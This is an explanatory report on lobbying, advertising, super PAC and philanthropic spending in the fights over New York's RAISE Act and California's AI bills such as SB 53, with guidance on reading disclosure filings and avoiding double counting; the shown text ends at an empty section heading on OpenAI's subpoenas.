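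COELIG's public data could settle this. According to Reinvent Albany's *Ethics Commission Publishes Trove of NYS Lobbying Filings*, the state's open data site has filings back to 2019, including registrations, lobbyists' reports and clients' reports. The best starting point is the dataset *Lobbyist Bi-Monthly Reports*, because it includes organisations that lobby only through their own staff. A search should cover each organisation's legal names and both of the RAISE Act's bill numbers. When one firm hires another for part of the work, each should report only its own share, so their fees can be added together, unlike those of subcontractors in California.

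### Lobbying between passage and signature

Passing the legislature in June 2025 was about the midpoint of the RAISE Act's progress. The table sets the steps from then on beside the due dates for lobbyists' reports, which move by a day or two when they fall on a weekend:

| Period | Reports due | The RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | 15 July 2025 | The legislature passed the bill |
| July–August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | Anthropic registered in July |
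| September–October 2025 | 15 November 2025 | Talks with Hochul were still to begin in earnest in early October |
| November–December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | Hochul signed the bill on 19 December |
| January–February 2026 | 15 March 2026 | Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January |
| March–April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March |

A count that stops at the end of the session would leave out Anthropic and most of the campaign for a veto. Chamber of Progress and CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill in June, after the vote. The American Innovators Network did not start its public campaign until that month, so most of the money in its contracts was probably for work after the bill passed.

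Supporters also kept campaigning. Four days before the signing, The Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025) urged Governor Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. But supporters had needed to campaign during the session to get the bill passed, while some of its best-funded opponents arrived near the end. Counting spending only through June would probably overstate the supporters' share of spending over the whole fight.

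Clients pay lobbyists almost as much after the session ends as during it. Lobbyists in New York earned about $56 million in November and December 2025, about 2 per cent less than the $57.5 million they had earned in January and February, when legislators were in Albany. Both figures come from COELIG's *Preliminary Total Lobbying Spending Up 19% in January-February* (2026), the first by subtraction. Many clients pay monthly retainers, and some lobbying concerns city government or regulations, so steady fees don't prove that lobbyists work on bills all year. A client's total for the first half of the year could therefore be only about half of what it paid for the whole year.

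When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the public could read lobbyists' reports covering activity through October and clients' reports through June. Reports on the weeks when her office was settling the changes with legislators came out in mid-January, after the amending bill had been introduced. Disclosure was still faster than in California, where the newest reports available when Newsom signed SB 53 covered spending through June.

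Lobbying on the amendments after 6 January 2026 may appear under a different number because they were a new bill. A search for S6953 and A6453 alone could therefore miss lobbying on the text that now governs developers. A complete total would run from the drafts of late 2024 to the end of March 2026 and include the numbers of both the original and the amending bill.

The forms can also make a shift from opposing a bill to seeking changes look like continued opposition. The American Innovators Network asked for a veto of the RAISE Act. At the signing, it said in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that it appreciated Hochul's changes for "Little Tech" but still worried about a patchwork of state rules. If the network spent the autumn asking for those changes, its reports would list the same bill as they had in June. The contracts and the officials lobbied might help date the shift, but the amounts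 would not.

### The figures for 2026

Lobbyists across New York reported $82.4 million in spending for March and April 2026, 23.4 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to COELIG's *Preliminary Total Lobbying Spending for March-April* (2026). Uber and Citizens for Affordable Rates accounted for much of the rise, with expenses of about $4.5 million each, and AI was not the main cause.

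Uber gave the group $9.1 million of the $10.3 million it reported for the first half of the year, so the statewide total probably counts much of the same money twice. If Andreessen Horowitz or another investor reported its payments to the American Innovators Network as lobbying, adding its total to the network's would also double-count spending on AI bills.

In January and February, when legislators were considering the RAISE Act's amendments, eight of the ten most-lobbied bills were budget bills. Statewide growth in lobbying therefore does not measure spending on AI lobbying in those months.

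Later in the year, the legislature passed bills on AI chatbots and data centres. In October, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez urged Hochul to sign them (Gonzalez, 2026, *New York still needs more AI regulation*). By 9 November, Hochul had signed a bill limiting the chatbot features available to children, and other bills were still waiting for a decision (Lewis, 2026, *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*).

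Any total for these bills is still incomplete. Lobbyists' reports for September and October were due in mid-November, but their reports for November and December are not due until 15 January 2027, nor are clients' reports for the whole second half of the year. California's filings for the end of its 2026 session came out on 31 October, so a comparison between the states made before mid-January would include California's busiest months and only part of New York's.

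## Money that the lobbying reports leave out

Lobbying reports in both states cover payments to influence bills, regulations and similar decisions. They exclude election spending, gifts that companies make to charities at an official's request, and most of the work a nonprofit does before a bill exists. Some companies spend more on these excluded activities than on lobbying. Meta gave more than $25 million to 44 political committees in 2025, according to CalMatters, over five times its lobbying total in Sacramento that year.

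Most of this spending leaves a public record somewhere, but the records overlap.

| Kind of spending | Public record | Who supplies the figures | What a reader might count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertisements | Ad libraries, and some lobbying reports | Platforms and advertisers | One advertisement in both records |
| California elections | Cal-Access campaign filings | Committees and large donors | A company's gift and what the committee buys with it |
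| Federal elections | Federal Election Commission (FEC) | Committees | Transfers within a network of committees |
| Behested payments | FPPC | The official who asked for the money | A payment that two officials requested |
| Grants to nonprofits | Tax returns | Funders and recipients | The grant and what the nonprofit spends it on |

### Advertising

The best-documented advertising about a frontier AI bill came from the American Innovators Network, the venture-backed coalition that opposed the RAISE Act. Transformer found that it spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the act from late June 2025, and between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook from the start of June to early August. The total is about $117,000 to $130,000, though some of the advertisements were aimed at other New York bills.

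The figures come from ad libraries, the public databases where Google and Meta list political advertisements. Meta gives a price range for each advertisement, so the Facebook total has a lower and an upper figure. The libraries also show who paid, when the advertisement ran and roughly how often people saw it. X does not provide spending data. Neither state's lobbying law requires platforms to publish their prices, because it is the advertiser who has to report.

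Counting how often an advertisement appeared on X would not show how much the network spent there, because the price per showing differs between platforms. The network paid about $10 per thousand showings on Google, which showed its advertisements more than 6 million times, and roughly three times that rate on Facebook, which showed them about 2 million times.

A second group, the AI Alliance, began advertising on 23 November 2025, less than four weeks before Hochul signed the act. The Verge article *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* estimates the cost at $17,000 to $25,000, based on Meta's ad library. The two groups' advertising therefore cost at least $134,000. The total is higher because the network also sent New Yorkers text messages in the weeks before Hochul's deadline, according to San Francisco Public Press, and text messages do not appear in any ad library.

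The network's New York lobbying reports should also include advertisements that asked people to contact the governor, and one of its lobbying contracts covered social media and petitions. Adding the ad library figures to the network's lobbying total would probably count some of the money twice, so they are best used to check those filings. Transformer and The Verge looked only at the opponents' advertising, so their articles don't show what supporters spent.

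TechEquity Action, an allied advocacy group, ran the most expensive single advertising campaign. The $1 million statewide campaign began in autumn 2026 and sent Californians to a website about technology companies' election spending, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree*. That is at least five times what TechEquity spent on state issue advocacy in 2025. Advertisements about money in politics that mention neither a bill nor a candidate can fall outside both the lobbying reports and the election filings.

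### California's legislative elections

An independent expenditure is election spending that the buyer does not coordinate with the candidate. California does not limit it, and committees report it on Cal-Access in campaign filings, not lobbying filings. Three committees with technology money spent a combined $43.6 million on the 2026 legislative races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026).

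| Committee | Main funders | Spent on legislative races | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow California | Chris Larsen, Tim Draper | $24 million | None on any particular issue |
| California Leads | Meta, Google | $17 million | None on any particular issue |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | Meta | $2.6 million | Elect people receptive to "AI innovation" |

Only the smallest of the three, with 6 per cent of the money, declared an aim related to AI. California Leads is harder to classify because Meta and Google were lobbying on AI bills while they financed it. A cautious range for election spending against AI regulation is $2.6 million, for Meta's committee alone, to $19.6 million if California Leads is included.

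Grow California does not belong in that range. Larsen made his fortune in cryptocurrency, Draper is a venture capitalist, and they presented the committee as a counterweight to labour unions. Larsen has invested in Anthropic, and he said in October 2026 that California should stop building data centres until it had more rules on AI. But his committee spent millions opposing Jackie Elward, an Assembly candidate who wanted a moratorium on "anything related to AI". Its spending has not consistently favoured one side on AI, so any table should list it separately.

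A committee can spend far more or far less than a company gives it. Meta put $20 million into its own California committee in 2025, and the committee still had $19.7 million at the start of 2026, according to *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026). The committee spent $2.6 million on legislative races, about an eighth of what Meta gave. California Leads received $5 million each from Meta and Google in 2025 and had more than $9.5 million left at the end of the year. It then spent $17 million, so it must have raised more in 2026.

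CalMatters put AI and cryptocurrency companies' spending to influence California politics in 2025 at $39 million, but about $29 million of that was still in these two committees' accounts at the end of the year. Adding the $39 million to the committees' 2026 spending would therefore count much of the same money twice. Committee spending is the safer measure of election activity, while a company's contributions alone are the safer measure of its commitment.

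Freeman's headline also overstates California's share of the money. The other $45 million of Meta's $65 million went to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in several states and reports to the Internal Revenue Service. It had spent just over $329,000 by the end of 2025. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) named Illinois and Texas as other states where Meta's committees would support candidates.

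Google was a major funder of Legislative Action PAC, which with its offshoots spent at least $6 million on Republican candidates between April and October, according to California Political Review's *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026). AT&T and oil and gas companies also funded the PAC, so only part of that money came from Google. Meta gave nearly $1.2 million to groups supporting Xavier Becerra for governor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Becerra backers with business in Sacramento spend tens of millions* (2026). In August 2025, Meta also gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators (at most $118,000 combined).

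Almost all the candidates the new committees favoured won. None of these counts lists an AI safety group as a spender in the legislative races. The best-documented money on the other side came from unions, which had many concerns besides AI.

After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the bill on children's AI companions, the founder of Common Sense Media filed a ballot initiative to restore its protections, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. OpenAI pledged $10 million to a committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition and was its only funder as of April 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The pledge is more than 60 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in California in 2025. A critic quoted by LAist described such a measure as a "negotiating arm within the legislature". If that is right, the $10 million served partly as lobbying, but it appears only in campaign filings,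 and only once OpenAI has paid it. The committee's stated purpose is to regulate AI, so counting the money as spending against regulation would require a judgement about OpenAI's motive.

### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over a frontier AI law was a congressional primary. Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, ran for the US House of Representatives in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman support, began opposing him in November 2025. Because the seat is federal, the committees reported their spending to the FEC, and New York's lobbying data include none of it.

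Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the fullest breakdown.

| Source of money | Helped | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Bores's opponents | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, in the Public First network | Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, Larsen's committee | Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, from AI workers and people linked to AI safety | Bores | $2.5 million |
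| Employees of AI companies, giving to his campaign | Bores | Over $450,000 |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

The committees that favoured regulation spent more than twice as much on the race as Leading the Future did. Lasher still beat Bores, by 39 per cent to 35 with most of the votes counted. Bloomberg spent more to help Lasher than Leading the Future spent on the race, but his money should not count as AI industry spending. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and of Hochul, and after winning he said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies interested in the race.

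Published spending figures for this race differ by date and by which committees they include. A week before the primary, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, reported $7.6 million in spending against Bores and more than $10 million for him. The Intercept later counted $21.3 million in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That total covers only the Leading the Future and Public First networks and matches Transformer's figures for them. Adding Larsen's committee and DREAM NYC gives Transformer's total of $27 million.

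The main risk in adding up federal filings is counting transfers between committees twice. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican arm. Adding up everything the three committees paid out would count that $20 million twice unless the transfers were subtracted. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules.

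Public First also transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won his seat. The $3 million may be counted again in the receiving committee's own spending.

Public First put its nationwide spending on the 2026 elections at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Much of that money went to races in states such as Utah, North Carolina and Florida and has no direct bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The spending on the Bores and Wiener races is the part relevant to a comparison limited to California and New York.

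Spending and fundraising figures for the same committee can also appear to conflict. Citation Needed, a site that tracks election money, listed $23.3 million in spending by the Public First network but only $12.9 million raised. Committees must report large independent expenditures within a day or two but disclose donors only in periodic filings, so the spending shows up first. The $23.3 million is probably reliable, because adding the $27.4 million that UA.News gives for Leading the Future's spending on primaries produces The Intercept's total of $50.7 million for both networks.

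### Anthropic's $40 million

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, is the parent of the Public First committees. Anthropic has given it $40 million in two equal gifts, the first in February 2026. Anthropic said in its announcement that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group may not spend the money on elections at any level of government.

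Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections, although news organisations had widely assumed that the first gift would pay for election advertising. Anthropic disclosed the restriction after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Adding the $40 million to the committees' election spending would therefore be a mistake, and could also count money twice if Public First Action used other funds to pay the committees.

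A restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly. Public First Action ran an advertisement telling New Jersey voters to call a congressman and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". That may count as education under the tax rules, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. Anthropic's money can pay for such work, which frees more of the group's other money for elections. The tax rules limit this, because election work can't be a 501(c)(4) group's primary activity. Lawyers usually take that to mean it must stay below half of the group's spending.

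Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group does not have to name its donors. Anthropic chose to disclose its gifts, but many of the other backers remain unknown. The super PACs must disclose their donors. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First and five other Anthropic employees gave more than $2 million in total, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

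Those are personal gifts. Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2026, then backed out of a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees objected. If his money counts as OpenAI's, Amodei's should count as Anthropic's. The clearest method is to report company gifts, gifts from executives and staff, and committee spending separately. On that basis, Anthropic has given $40 million for policy campaigning, none of which may be spent on elections, and OpenAI has no recorded company gifts to the super PACs.

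Disclosure on the industry side is incomplete too. Perplexity, an AI search company and government contractor, gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* noted. A search of FEC data for "Perplexity" could miss the donation.

### Gifts that officials request

California officials can ask companies to give money to a charity or a public body, which the state calls a behested payment. An official has to report these payments once those made at that official's request by a single source reach $5,000 in a calendar year, according to *Legislative Update* (Nakano, 2026), a staff memo to the commissioners of the Fair Political Practices Commission. The company doesn't report the payment as lobbying, so a reader has to search the officials' reports for the company's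 name.

CalMatters found that Meta made 34 of these payments in 2025 at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties. They totaled $1,245,000, an average of about $36,600. Google made one, for $10,000, in June 2025. Scott Wiener requested it while SB 53 was before the legislature, but the sum is tiny for Google and the record shows no connection to the bill. Newsom's spokesperson said such gifts to independent charities do not influence the governor or any state decision.

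The payments may win goodwill, but the charity keeps the money and none of it pays for lobbying, so they should be counted in total political spending but not in total lobbying spending. The reporting threshold applies to each official separately. A company could give $4,900 at the request of each of 20 legislators, or $98,000 in all, without any of them having to report it.

CalMatters' total for Meta may leave out behested payments. The article puts Meta's spending on California politics at "nearly $30 million", but the company's election contributions, lobbying and behested payments add up to at least $30.8 million.

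AB 775, which the FPPC sponsored, would require officials to file their reports directly with the commission within 30 days of the end of the quarter in which payments reached the threshold. State officials now have 30 days to file with their own agency, which then has another 30 days to forward the report. Both houses passed the bill without a vote against it, and as of 1 September 2026 Newsom had not yet signed or vetoed it.

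### Google's petition and the astroturfing law

A company can also pay or persuade someone else to oppose a bill. In 2025, AB 566 proposed requiring web browsers to offer a setting that automatically tells websites not to share a user's personal data. Google, which makes the Chrome browser, took no public position. But it emailed small business owners, including one in Rhode Island, asking them to sign a petition against the bill, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a group that Google funds.

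Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, did not know about the emails until a reporter asked him, and his office said it had received no signatures from the campaign. Before the final vote, he delayed the bill's start date to 2027 and added liability protection for browser companies. He said he had taken input from "colleagues and stakeholders", which does not make clear whether Google asked for the changes.

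Google reported no payment to the council for lobbying in California. It did report almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce and $2,500 to TechNet, both of which opposed the bill. Google's lobbying total already includes both payments, so adding the associations' totals could count them twice. The emails probably cost Google very little because it already had the mailing list, so even a perfect spending report would make this campaign look small.

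Campaigners call it astroturfing when an organisation fakes public support. California already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating a "fictitious appearance" of public opinion on a bill, and from writing to officials in the name of an invented person, or of a real person without their consent. AB 1736 extends the ban to lobbyist employers, which include Google and most other large companies that lobby in Sacramento. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 and the Senate 36 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1736* (2026). Newsom signed it on 13 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

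The new law would probably not have stopped the petition, because the business owners were real and could choose whether to sign. A false claim about who belongs to a group might be riskier. The Connected Commerce Council once published a directory of 5,000 small businesses, and many of them told Politico that they were not members. AB 1736 also adds no requirements to the lobbying reports, so a company that pays for a lawful campaign under another group's name need not disclose any more than before.

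### Staff time, research and grants

Election spending also supports the AI safety groups, but their own unreported work is more likely to be staff time, research and polling. Much of the staff time can go unreported in California because an employee's pay counts only above a 10 per cent threshold. If a nonprofit has four employees who each earn $120,000 a year and spend 9 per cent of their time on a bill, their work costs $10,800 a quarter, and none of it counts. A company with forty such employees could leave out $108,000 a quarter.

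Letters are another example. San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters that New York legislators received on the RAISE Act supported it. Some must have taken paid staff a day or more to write and organise, while others came from volunteers. Supporters also had a poll in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed the act. An organisation that lobbies in California should report the cost of a poll it commissions to influence a bill there, but a research group that doesn't lobby can publish the same poll and report nothing to the state.

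Foundations pay for some of this work. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Omidyar Network both fund AI policy. Their grants do not appear in California's lobbying reports, and New York requires only some clients to name their donors. Federal tax returns are the main alternative source for this information.

Grants are easiest to trace through the funder's tax return. A private foundation's annual return, Form 990-PF, lists each grant with the recipient and the amount. Other nonprofits list grants of more than $5,000 to organisations on Form 990. The public copy of the recipient's return usually leaves out donors' names, so Encode's return alone would not show who paid for its work. A reader has to search the returns of likely funders for the recipient's legal name and, if possible, its tax number.

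Public tax returns can omit the original donor or appear long after a grant is made. If a donor gives through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a large charity, the return lists the charity instead. A funder organised as a limited liability company may not file a public return, although some publish their grants voluntarily. With an extension, a nonprofit whose financial year ends in December has until the following November to file, so grants made in 2026 may not be visible until late 2027.

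A grant is also a poor measure of lobbying. Private foundations can't earmark grants for it, and a research charity may spend only a small share of its income on legislation. If a foundation gives a charity $2 million over two years and the charity spends 5 per cent of it on a California bill, $100,000 of the grant goes to the bill. Adding the full grant to the charity's lobbying spending would count that $100,000 twice and include $1.9 million that had nothing to do with the bill.

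Many charities report their lobbying on Schedule C of Form 990. The figure combines federal, state and local lobbying, so it is an upper limit on what a charity spent on any one bill. For a charity with no state filings, it may be the only lobbying figure available.

### Meetings, drafts and letters

Some influence leaves no public record. Even New York's lobbying reports, which list the officials lobbied, do not include what the lobbyist asked for or any wording the lobbyist supplied.

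San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had requested the late changes to SB 53 that reduced fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and removed outside audits. Wiener did not respond to its request for documents about his contacts with industry representatives. Legislative officials declined to release them, citing the Legislative Open Records Act's exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The successive versions of the bill show which words changed, but not who proposed the changes.

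The exemption also protects supporters. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and any drafts or emails they sent to Wiener's office are as hard to obtain as Google's or Meta's would be.

In New York, the governor's office and the legislators negotiated the RAISE Act's chapter amendments in private, so the public has to rely on what participants chose to say. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the talks and that Hochul's office insisted on using California's approach. He did not say who had persuaded her office.

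Governor Hochul was raising campaign money at the same time. Bores co-hosted an October 2025 event that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. She later raised money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway, then a donor to Leading the Future, and the president of Tech:NYC. State campaign filings can show each contribution, but hosts may have raised far more than they gave, and the filings will not show what anyone said to her about the bill.

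Position letters are easier to get. Organisations send them to the California Legislature to support or oppose a bill, and often explain which amendments would change their position. The legislature does not publish the letters, but the Assembly releases them on request, usually within three to ten days, according to Cai (2026), *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options*. The letters would help readers compare the two sides because they include positions that most lobbying reports omit.

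Two bills in 2026, AB 2063 and AB 2557, would have required the legislature to put the letters online. Neither received a hearing in the Assembly Rules Committee, and both missed the 29 May deadline to pass the Assembly. The committee's chair said she supported wider access and would look for a way to provide it without a new law. Ten states, including Connecticut and New Hampshire, already publish some form of testimony or comments on bills. The California bills covered only letters that the legislature receives through its own online portal, so they would not have made public a company's veto request sent only to the governor.

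## How each side has used the comparison, and how to check a claim

Supporters of the bills argue that industry money crowds out the public. Opponents say that rich donors, or rival companies, are behind the campaign for regulation. Both sides cite real sums but often misstate what those sums cover.

### Did the money drown out the debate?

Alex Bores told Transformer in October 2025 that money had "drowned out" the debate on the RAISE Act. He had shown companies his drafts of the bill before introducing it. He said some venture firms would not tell him which terms they could accept, then spent money trying to kill the bill. He compared them to tobacco and oil companies that lose an argument and "carpet bomb the legislative process with money".

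Andrew Gounardes made a similar complaint to San Francisco Public Press in January 2026. He described well-funded groups that "parachute into New York and pay for all these online ads", and joked that the ads blamed his bill for the end of rainbows and ice cream.

The American Innovators Network's contracts, worth more than $250,000, and its advertising support part of this complaint. But nobody has published a spending figure for the supporters, so no one can calculate whether one side drowned out the other. Legislators heard from the supporters, who sent 73 of the 79 letters on the bill, and both houses passed it. The complaint fits the following six months better, when Hochul alone had to decide on the bill and the network was buying advertisements and sending text messages. The network did not respond to Transformer's requests for comment.

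San Francisco Public Press also wrote of a "multimillion-dollar bicoastal lobbying campaign". The documented spending on lobbying contracts and advertisements against the RAISE Act is well under $1 million. "Multimillion-dollar" is accurate only if it includes everything Meta and Google spent on lobbying in Sacramento, on any subject, or a super PAC's election funds.

The Tech Oversight Project did count election money when its director, Sacha Haworth, said in December 2025 that parents had pushed the act past "big-money opposition from Big Tech super PACs". She was referring to Leading the Future, whose biggest donors were a venture firm and individuals, not Big Tech companies. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds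 opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI said the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Meta and Google financed other committees.

The group's statement also dates the super PAC's launch to September 2024, nine months before the legislature passed the bill. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, date it to 2025, and Transformer was writing about the super PAC in August of that year. If it launched that August, it could not have influenced the June vote, but it could have influenced Hochul, because it named Bores as its first target while she was still deciding.

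In a letter the group helped to organise that month, parents made the more careful claim that some of the largest AI companies were waging "an aggressive lobbying campaign" in New York. Bloomberg Government had found that Meta and Alphabet were concentrating their New York lobbying spending on bills like this one, which supports the claim, although no one has published the amounts.

In California, The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* described lobbyists, advertisements and super PACs as a single "industry blitz" against AB 1064, the bill on children's AI companions. All three existed, but the super PAC money was for elections, and Meta's newest committee had only pledges of "tens of millions".

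### Why do companies have to spend so much?

Catherine Bracy, who founded TechEquity, asked this question in CalMatters in March 2026 and answered that "they're on the wrong side of history, and people don't like them very much". She argues that a popular cause needs little money, so heavy spending is a sign of weak public support.

Meta's $4.6 million of lobbying in 2025 was large for Sacramento but came to about $23 for every million dollars of its revenue, so a company might lobby heavily even if the public agreed with it. TechEquity spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy that year, more than OpenAI spent on lobbying. Bracy's reasoning can also count against her own side. In Bores's congressional primary, committees that favoured regulation spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, which would make regulation the unpopular cause.

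She made a stronger point in the same article, that legislators who see a "war chest" worry about how it could be used against them in a future election, even if nobody has spent it yet. Most of the technology money in California's election committees was unspent at the end of 2025. Meta replied that its money would help elect candidates of either party who "support and defend the American tech industry".

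Bracy was responding to CalMatters' finding that technology companies had spent more than $39 million to influence state politics in 2025. CalMatters itemised most of it:

| Company | Lobbying | Campaigns and parties | Gifts that officials requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $4,600,000 | $25,000,000 | $1,245,000 |
| Google | $3,500,000 | $5,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 | | |
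| Coinbase | $200,000 | $155,000 | $95,000 |
| Anthropic | $200,000 | | |
| OpenAI | $155,000 | | |
| Total | $8,955,000 | $30,155,000 | $1,350,000 |

These amounts add up to about $40.5 million, slightly more than the headline figure. Lobbying makes up 22 per cent and campaign money about three-quarters. Coinbase has no obvious stake in frontier AI bills, but it accounts for only about 1 per cent of the total. Removing Andreessen Horowitz as well, because of its cryptocurrency investments, would reduce it by less than another 1 per cent. Including campaign money therefore distorts the figure far more than including the cryptocurrency firms does.

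The $39 million includes Anthropic's spending, though Anthropic supported SB 53, and everything Meta and Google spent on other subjects, so not all of it went to fighting AI regulation. Oil and gas companies reach about the same total when their $5.3 million in campaign contributions is included, but they spent nearly four times as much on lobbying.

CalMatters' newsletter *Big Tech spends big in California* simplified the figure further by attributing all $39 million to "Big Tech". It also counted Coinbase's $60,000 gift to the California Democratic Party as part of the company's $200,000 of lobbying, whereas the full analysis counts it as part of $155,000 in campaign contributions.

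### Who speaks for small startups?

In 2024, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy" against SB 1047 and described the bill as a way for the leading AI companies to shut out competitors, Transformer reported that summer. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the argument most fully in a letter to Scott Wiener dated 2 August 2024, which gave several reasons why a $100 million threshold would not protect startups.

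Training costs were rising fast, and the computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year. Several startups the firm had funded had already raised well over $100 million to pay for training. The bill also covered modified copies of the largest models, however little the modification cost, and the firm said this would bring startups that build on other companies' open models under the bill. Developers would also have to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Large companies have lawyers on staff to manage that, but a startup would have to hire them.

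The point about lawyers is sound, because the cost of a legal review does not fall with the size of the company. The point about the threshold is weaker, because a startup that raises $100 million will not spend all of it on computing for one model. The bill's main test also set thresholds for both computing power and cost, so as computing became cheaper, a small company's model could pass the first and still fall short of the second. The firm compared the threshold to export controls from the 1990s that would now cover an iPhone, but those controls measured only computing speed. Its worry that a new state agency could change the definition from 2027 was better founded.

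In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) asked how a startup could afford to train a model more expensive than any known at the time but not afford to test it and report the results.

The firms' account of who stood to gain from SB 1047 is the weakest part of their argument. No large technology company publicly supported the bill, and Google and Meta opposed it. The letter cited concerns from "nearly every major developer and investor", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bill was designed to protect major developers. The two firms behind the letter also owned stakes in OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board.

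Andreessen Horowitz also spent about twice as much on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 as OpenAI did. But it has invested in nearly 100 AI companies, so it has a real interest in what startups pay to comply with the law, and its size does not make its argument about their costs wrong.

### A network of donors?

Opponents of the bills also argue that the groups behind them are less independent than they look. The strongest version of this argument is that a few wealthy donors fund several nonprofits that coordinate with each other, and that the public cannot see who is paying. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) made this case in April against Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53 together in 2025.

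The article reported that the two groups hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska within days of each other in January 2026. On 15 January, a Republican legislator introduced a bill they supported. By mid-March they had together spent nearly $50,000, in addition to staff time. In Utah that January, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, days before he introduced a bill both groups backed. Encode also paid for a poll there and used the results in mass text messages.

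Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that the philanthropies of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar were its main source of money. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds.

Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with both parties. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said that the project supports Republican and Democratic legislators, and that public support for AI rules probably explains why so many officials approach it.

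The Washington Examiner called the $50,000 spent on lobbying in Nebraska "a considerable sum" for one state. Meta spent that much on lobbying in California about every four days in 2025, though Nebraska is a much smaller state. The article gives no figure for what companies spent in Nebraska, so it doesn't show which side spent more.

The Nebraska figure helps estimate what the two groups spend in California, where no published count includes either of them. Split evenly, it comes to about $25,000 each for ten or eleven weeks, close to the $24,000 that TechEquity Action paid a Sacramento lobbying firm in one quarter. At that rate, two groups would spend about $200,000 a year in California, roughly what OpenAI and the American Innovators Network together reported there in the published counts for 2025. The rate comes from another state and year, but the estimate makes it plausible that AI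 safety groups match the spending of the industry's AI-only organisations. It gives no reason to think that they come near Meta or Google.

The evidence of coordination is solid but less damaging than the article implies, because the two groups' joint sponsorship of SB 53 was already public. The campaign donation in Utah is more awkward, because AI safety groups often criticise companies for donating to the legislators they lobby.

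Hidden donors are a bigger issue in elections. Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action passed to super PACs came from donors other than Anthropic who chose to remain anonymous. The group said it does not comment on its donors. On the industry side, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) alleges that the Leading the Future network hid payments through shell companies.

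Some people who want AI safety money in politics share part of the concern. Leicht argued in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington can use the wealth that AI company employees are about to acquire. He wrote that money flowing "too narrowly and visibly" provokes opponents and makes people suspicious.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

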